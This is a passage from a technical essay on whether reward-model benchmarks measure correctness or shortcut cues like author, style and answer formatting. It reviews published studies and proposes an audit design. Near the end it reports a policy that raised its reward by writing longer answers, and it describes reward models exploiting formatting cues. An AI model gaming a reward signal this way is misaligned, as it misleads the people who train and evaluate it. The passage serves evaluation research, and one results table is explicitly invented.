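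The scores above 50% must come from some connection between the prompt and the answer. That connection may be shallow, because a language model wrote each prompt after reading the four answers and may have repeated some of their wording. The benchmark also tests whether an answer suits a request, not whether it is correct. The same design would test correctness if researchers wrote pairs of questions like the two about the coat.

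### Changes that should not affect the ranking

Contrast sets test whether a reward model's score changes when an answer changes in a way that matters. This test needs to be paired with one that checks whether the score stays the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that gave every answer the same score would pass the second test but fail the first.

Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's pairs that should not affect which response is better. The changes included added quotation marks, typing errors, paraphrases and renamed variables in programs. Of seven ordinary reward models, the one that scored best on the original pairs was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

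One of the changes reveals a formatting difference that perfectly identifies the source of each solution in the mathematics pairs. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, while every incorrect solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would score 100% without processing any of the mathematics.

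When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Favouring the box leads to the correct solution in the original pairs and to the incorrect one in the swapped pairs. The drop therefore shows that the model did exploit the format to some extent, not just that it could have. The rest of each solution was unchanged, so other traces of authorship may still have affected the 73% score.

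Paraphrasing had a smaller effect. Llama-3-70B reworded both answers, making their styles more similar. A reward model that the team had trained in the standard way lost 4.9 points on the Reasoning section, compared with an average of 21.9 points for the other changes. This suggests that phrasing wasn't the main reason for the model's success. However, Reasoning includes code as well as mathematics, and a paraphrase can preserve traces of the author in the answer's content.

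Rewriting only one answer in a pair would make it sound like the model that rewrote it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoid this by rewriting twice. A language model first rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, then rewrites the result to remove that feature. The researchers compare only the two rewrites. Because the same model produced both, its style should affect them about equally.

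The study tested pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. The reward models preferred jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and favoured flattery less often than people did.

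Across the five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' training data may be partly responsible, since training can apparently turn a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time.

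These results are about preference, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen on a correctness benchmark. A vague answer also contains less information to check, so vagueness is not only a matter of style.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the exaggerated features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench scores. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models' preference had already matched people's and the training overcorrected it.

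### Whether small edits resemble real mistakes

Reward models rarely have to choose between a correct solution and a copy with one altered inference. A language model's wrong drafts often use a different method, misread the question or stop early. A reward model could do badly on contrast sets and still be useful for choosing between drafts. Kim and colleagues found some support for this objection in coding tasks, where accuracy on whole programs with natural errors predicted best-of-N results better than accuracy on RewardBench's pairs of nearly identical programs.

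The objection is a good reason not to use accuracy on small edits to predict how a reward model will perform in training, but it doesn't make high scores on pairs with different authors any more trustworthy. If a reward model scores 98% on those pairs but can't tell a correct inference from an incorrect one in otherwise identical text, it must be using something else in the answers. That could be a legitimate sign of poor reasoning, such as a missing step, or a feature that identifies the author.

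Natural mistakes by a single model, as in RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, are more realistic, but they give researchers less control because a right and a wrong draft can also differ in method, length and confidence.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking a wrong draft that a language model produced, correcting its first mistake by hand, and carrying the correction through to the end. The pair would then contain a real mistake and differ only where the correction required it. However, edited text may read less smoothly, and a reward model that penalized this would tend to reject the corrected solution. If researchers made half of the pairs this way and the other half by inserting a mistake into a correct draft, the penalty would favor the correct solution about as often as the wrong one.

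## Estimating how much accuracy the source explains

One can estimate how much a cue contributes to a reward model's score by comparing the model's accuracy on pairs where the cue favors the correct response with its accuracy on pairs where the cue favors the incorrect one. Published results allow this calculation for style on RM-Bench, but not for source on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

### The pull of style on RM-Bench

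In RM-Bench's easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the incorrect one does. Zhu and colleagues report that version 0.2 of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scores 88.4% on the easy pairs and 47.5% on the hard ones. Its balanced score and pull, in percentage points, are:

$$B = \frac{88.4 + 47.5}{2} = 67.95 \qquad\qquad S = \frac{88.4 - 47.5}{2} = 20.45$$

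For the log-odds version, an accuracy of 88.4% means 0.884/0.116 = 7.62 wins per loss, and the logarithm of that is 2.031. An accuracy of 47.5% means 0.905 wins per loss, with a logarithm of −0.100. So:

$$q = \frac{2.031 - 0.100}{2} = 0.965 \qquad\qquad d = \frac{2.031 + 0.100}{2} = 1.065$$

In the normal pairs the two styles match, so d drops out and the predicted accuracy is 1/(1 + e^−0.965), or 72.4%. The measured accuracy is 73.7%. The table shows the same calculation for FsfairX, another reward model built on Llama 3.

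| Reward model | Easy | Hard | B | S | q | d | Normal, predicted | Normal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 88.4% | 47.5% | 68.0% | 20.5 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 44.9% | 65.7% | 20.8 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 69.6% | 71.6% |

Both predictions are slightly low, perhaps because the effect of style varies between pairs. A short answer differs more in style from a long, formatted one than a long answer does from the same text with formatting. Suppose q is 1 in every pair, but d is 0 in half the pairs and 2 in the other half. Easy accuracy would be 84.2% and hard accuracy 50%, so the formula would predict 69.8% on matched pairs, when the true figure would be 73.1%.

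The pull of about 20 points is an average of two unequal effects. Compared with its score on normal pairs, Skywork's reward model gains 14.7 points when style favours the correct answer and loses 26.2 when style favours the incorrect one. Accuracy has less room to rise than to fall. For a benchmark that contains only pairs where style favours the correct answer, the 14.7-point gain is the relevant figure, because it estimates how much the reported score would drop without the style cue.

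Liu and colleagues' results for mathematics alone show how misleading aligned pairs can be. Their Skywork figures are for an earlier version of the reward model. The Tulu model in the table has 13 billion parameters and was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Reward model, mathematics pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gain from style (easy minus normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% | 37.2 |
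| Skywork 8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 21.7 |
| FsfairX | 82.7% | 65.3% | 41.8% | 17.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% | 3.9 |

The Tulu model ranks first on the easy pairs and InternLM2-7B ranks last. Their positions reverse on the normal pairs, where the Tulu model does no better than guessing. Someone who used only the easy pairs would therefore choose the reward model that is worst at finding mistakes.

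These estimates measure the effect of style, not of source, because the two answers in most pairs have the same author. An author's writing has many features besides length and formatting. Liu and colleagues mention one reward model that strongly preferred programs that came with no explanation, a feature their style categories don't cover.

The estimate also does not carry over to RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solutions there are usually shorter, so a preference for detail should have hurt Skywork's reward model, but the model got almost all of the pairs right. Mistakes that were easier to detect, or some other difference between the solutions, must have outweighed length.

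### One score and two unknowns

RewardBench's mathematics subset has no pairs in which the person is wrong and the language model is right, so for a reward model that favours the human solutions, it gives A⁺ but not A⁻. With only A⁺, the log-odds formula gives the sum of q and d but not their separate values. ArmoRM's 98.7% accuracy puts that sum at about 4.3, and every row of this table fits it equally well.

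| Checking (q) | Source (d) | Human right, model wrong | Same-source pairs | Model right, human wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 3.3 | 1.0 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 2.15 | 2.15 | 98.7% | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 98.7% | 73.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 4.3 | 98.7% | 50.0% | 1.3% |

Only the first column of percentages has been measured. The first row describes a strong checker, and the last describes a pure source detector. A source effect could also be negative, and ArmoRM would then be a better checker than we would infer from its score.

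### What other evidence narrows

When Wu and colleagues swapped the boxed and headed answer formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The swap lets us separate the effect of format from other traces of the source. If we take the first figure as 95%, the balanced score is 84% and the pull is 11 points. In log-odds, q is 1.97 and d is 0.97, so the model would score about 88% if both solutions used the same format. The difference in format therefore accounts for roughly seven of the 95 points. Other traces of authorship may account for part of the remaining 88.

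Kim and colleagues changed the sources of the solutions by having GPT-4o rewrite the correct ones and taking errors from a pool of other language models. Four of the reward models discussed earlier had scored above 94% on the original pairs. On the new pairs, InternLM2-7B lost 20 points, Skywork 29, ArmoRM 31 and the OpenAssistant model 45. These drops would measure how much the original sources contributed to accuracy if the new errors were as easy to find as the old ones and the new pairs had no source cues.

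Neither condition is certain to hold, because the new errors may differ in difficulty and GPT-4o's style may act as a new cue. The range of 20 to 45 points is therefore a rough guide to how much those four scores depended on who wrote the solutions and what kinds of mistakes they made, not a measurement of source detection.

The same results also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that each author adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If that were true, replacing the human solutions with GPT-4o's rewrites would have the same effect whichever errors they were compared with. For ArmoRM, the replacement lowered the log-odds by 2.4 against base GPT-4's errors but by only 0.3 against the pool's. So the effect of an author depends on who wrote the other answer, and an estimate for one pair of authors may not apply to another.

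### An audit that would give the estimate

To apply the crossed design to source, researchers would need a right and a wrong solution to each problem from both a person and a language model. The wrong human solutions are the hard part because textbooks print correct solutions and most wrong ones come from students, so a reward model could learn to tell textbook authors from students. Students should therefore write both the right and wrong human solutions. Likewise, both machine-written solutions should be ordinary drafts from the same language model, with no deliberate mistakes.

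Someone should then put all four solutions into the same typeface and answer format, and two people who know neither the author nor the recorded label should check each one. Wrong labels can be mistaken for source preference. If 5% of the pairs with a correct machine solution were mislabeled and none of the other pairs were, a perfect checker would score 95% on the first group and 100% on the second, a pull of 2.5 points.

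A source classifier, trained on other problems to recognise human writing, should rank the same pairs. Reporting its accuracy beside each reward model's would show how well a judge could do from authorship alone. A third language model should also paraphrase all four solutions. If a reward model's preference for one source weakens as the classifier's accuracy falls, wording is probably responsible. If the preference remains when the classifier can no longer tell the authors apart, the cause may be a difference in the kinds of mistakes that people and language models make.

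Every figure needs a confidence interval. With an accuracy of 95% on 447 pairs, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{447}} = 0.0103$$

The standard error is about one percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 93% to 97%. The source's pull is calculated from two accuracies and has its own standard error. Because both groups of pairs come from the same problems, researchers should estimate that error by repeatedly resampling whole problems.

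Here are invented results for two reward models, Alder and Birch, on 400 problems. The classifier counts as right when the solution it rates as more human-like is the correct one.

| Pairs | Alder | Birch | Source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right, model wrong | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model right, human wrong | 91.0% | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| Both solutions by people | 92.5% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
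| Both solutions by the model | 94.0% | 79.5% | 50.0% |
| Human right, model wrong, paraphrased | 94.5% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Model right, human wrong, paraphrased | 91.5% | 61.0% | 19.0% |

On a benchmark like RewardBench's mathematics subset, which has only the first kind of pair, Alder and Birch would both score 95%. They differ in the second row, which gives Alder a pull of (95 − 91)/2 = 2 points and Birch a pull of (95 − 42)/2 = 26.5 points. If the two groups of pairs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.2 to 3.8 points for Alder and 23.9 to 29.1 points for Birch.

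Alder averages 93.3% and Birch 78.3% on the same-source pairs, where the source can't help them. The source therefore accounts for about two points of Alder's 95% accuracy and 17 points of Birch's. Since guessing would score 50%, it accounts for about 4% of Alder's advantage over guessing and 37% of Birch's. The log-odds formula predicts same-source averages of 93.3% and 78.8% from the first two rows alone. Agreement this close would be a reason to trust the formula.

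Paraphrasing cuts Birch's d from 1.63 to 0.77, while its q barely changes, from 1.31 to 1.22. About half of the source effect therefore came from wording that paraphrasing removed. The classifier can still identify the human solution in 81% of pairs, so some or all of the remaining effect could come from traces of the source that paraphrasing left in the text.

### Prediction as a rival test

Another way to judge a benchmark is to check whether reward models that score higher on it give better results in use. Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, around this test. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked them with each of nine reward models. For each prompt, a reward model's top-ranked answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected one. They trained a copy of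 the Llama model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

The copies' Arena ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the untrained language model had 1178. Four copies scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. Accuracy on the benchmark's human votes predicted these ratings best, and the reported correlation for the benchmark overall was 0.77. Average accuracy on the correctness half also predicted the ratings well, and mathematics was the most predictive of its five subjects. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

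With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks somewhat better than it is. The nine models were among the strongest available, which leaves little variation for any benchmark to predict.

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores track performance at best-of-N selection, using 113 reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and each reward model picked one answer per question. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the picks was 0.87. The team chose a fairly weak language model because a stronger one was right so often that which answer was picked hardly mattered.

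Training gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
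| The same, but taught reversed preferences | 3 | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model or different prompts | 5 | 87.1–89.3 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

In the first group, the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the language models trained with them perform nearly equally well. The reward models in the third group have the highest RewardBench scores but improved the language models much less. Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller improvements to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model it trained, in either their base models or their training prompts.

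Any correlation calculated from these figures depends heavily on which reward models are included. Across all 17, RewardBench scores and training results have a correlation of 0.81. Without the three that learned reversed preferences, the correlation is −0.81.

### What good prediction leaves open

A benchmark can predict results without measuring correctness. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores and 0.98 with RM-Bench scores. The three benchmarks rank these models almost identically, even though they differ greatly in how much the source of a response can reveal about which response is correct. If stronger base models produced reward models with a stronger preference for human writing, a benchmark that measured only that preference would still predict results well.

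The choice of outcome also matters, because Arena votes depend partly on style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for length and formatting, the human-vote measures predicted the ratings slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

Best-of-N selection is a better check on source detection because all the drafts come from the same model. If a benchmark measured only a preference for some sources over others, there would be no direct reason for its scores to predict best-of-N performance. RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 with that performance is therefore some evidence that it measures more than source preference, though reward models that judge correctness well could still be gaining extra points on it by detecting the source.

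### What poor prediction leaves open

Mismatched base models and prompts are enough to produce negative correlations like RewardBench's, so those correlations don't show that its scores reflect authorship. RewardBench 2 draws its answers from many language models, and its scores also correlate negatively with the training results, at −0.72, when the three reversed reward models are excluded.

Benchmarks can also fail to predict an outcome because they test a different skill. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

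A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. *R-Align* compared how well generative reward models worked in training. On the preference dataset HelpSteer3, plain accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the training results, but the models' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%. A stricter score, which also required a sound justification, correlated at 0.95. This supports the idea that picking the right answer for the wrong reason harms training, although an unsound justification may have nothing to do with authorship.

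*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that some of a reward model's ranking errors are harmless in training and a few help, whereas reward accuracy counts all errors equally. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually improved predictions of training results, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A benchmark could therefore measure correctness perfectly and still predict training results poorly.

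Training can also lead a language model to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer and longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper found that this kind of weakness mattered more for the final result than RewardBench scores.

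To find out whether a reward model's preference for an author does harm in use, researchers have to change the preference and keep everything else fixed. Zhu and colleagues came close. They had Skywork's reward model label pairs of answers by GPT-4o-mini and the overrated Gemma model, before and after correcting its preference for the Gemma model, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of labels. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the share of instructions followed under lenient marking rose from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original labels and to 74.5% with the corrected ones. Under the strictest marking, the score fell from 56.8% to 56.2% with the original labels and rose to 57.7% with the corrected ones. The corrected labels did better on both measures, but IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so differences this small could be chance. IFEval also tests whether an answer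 follows instructions about its form, which a wrong answer can also do.
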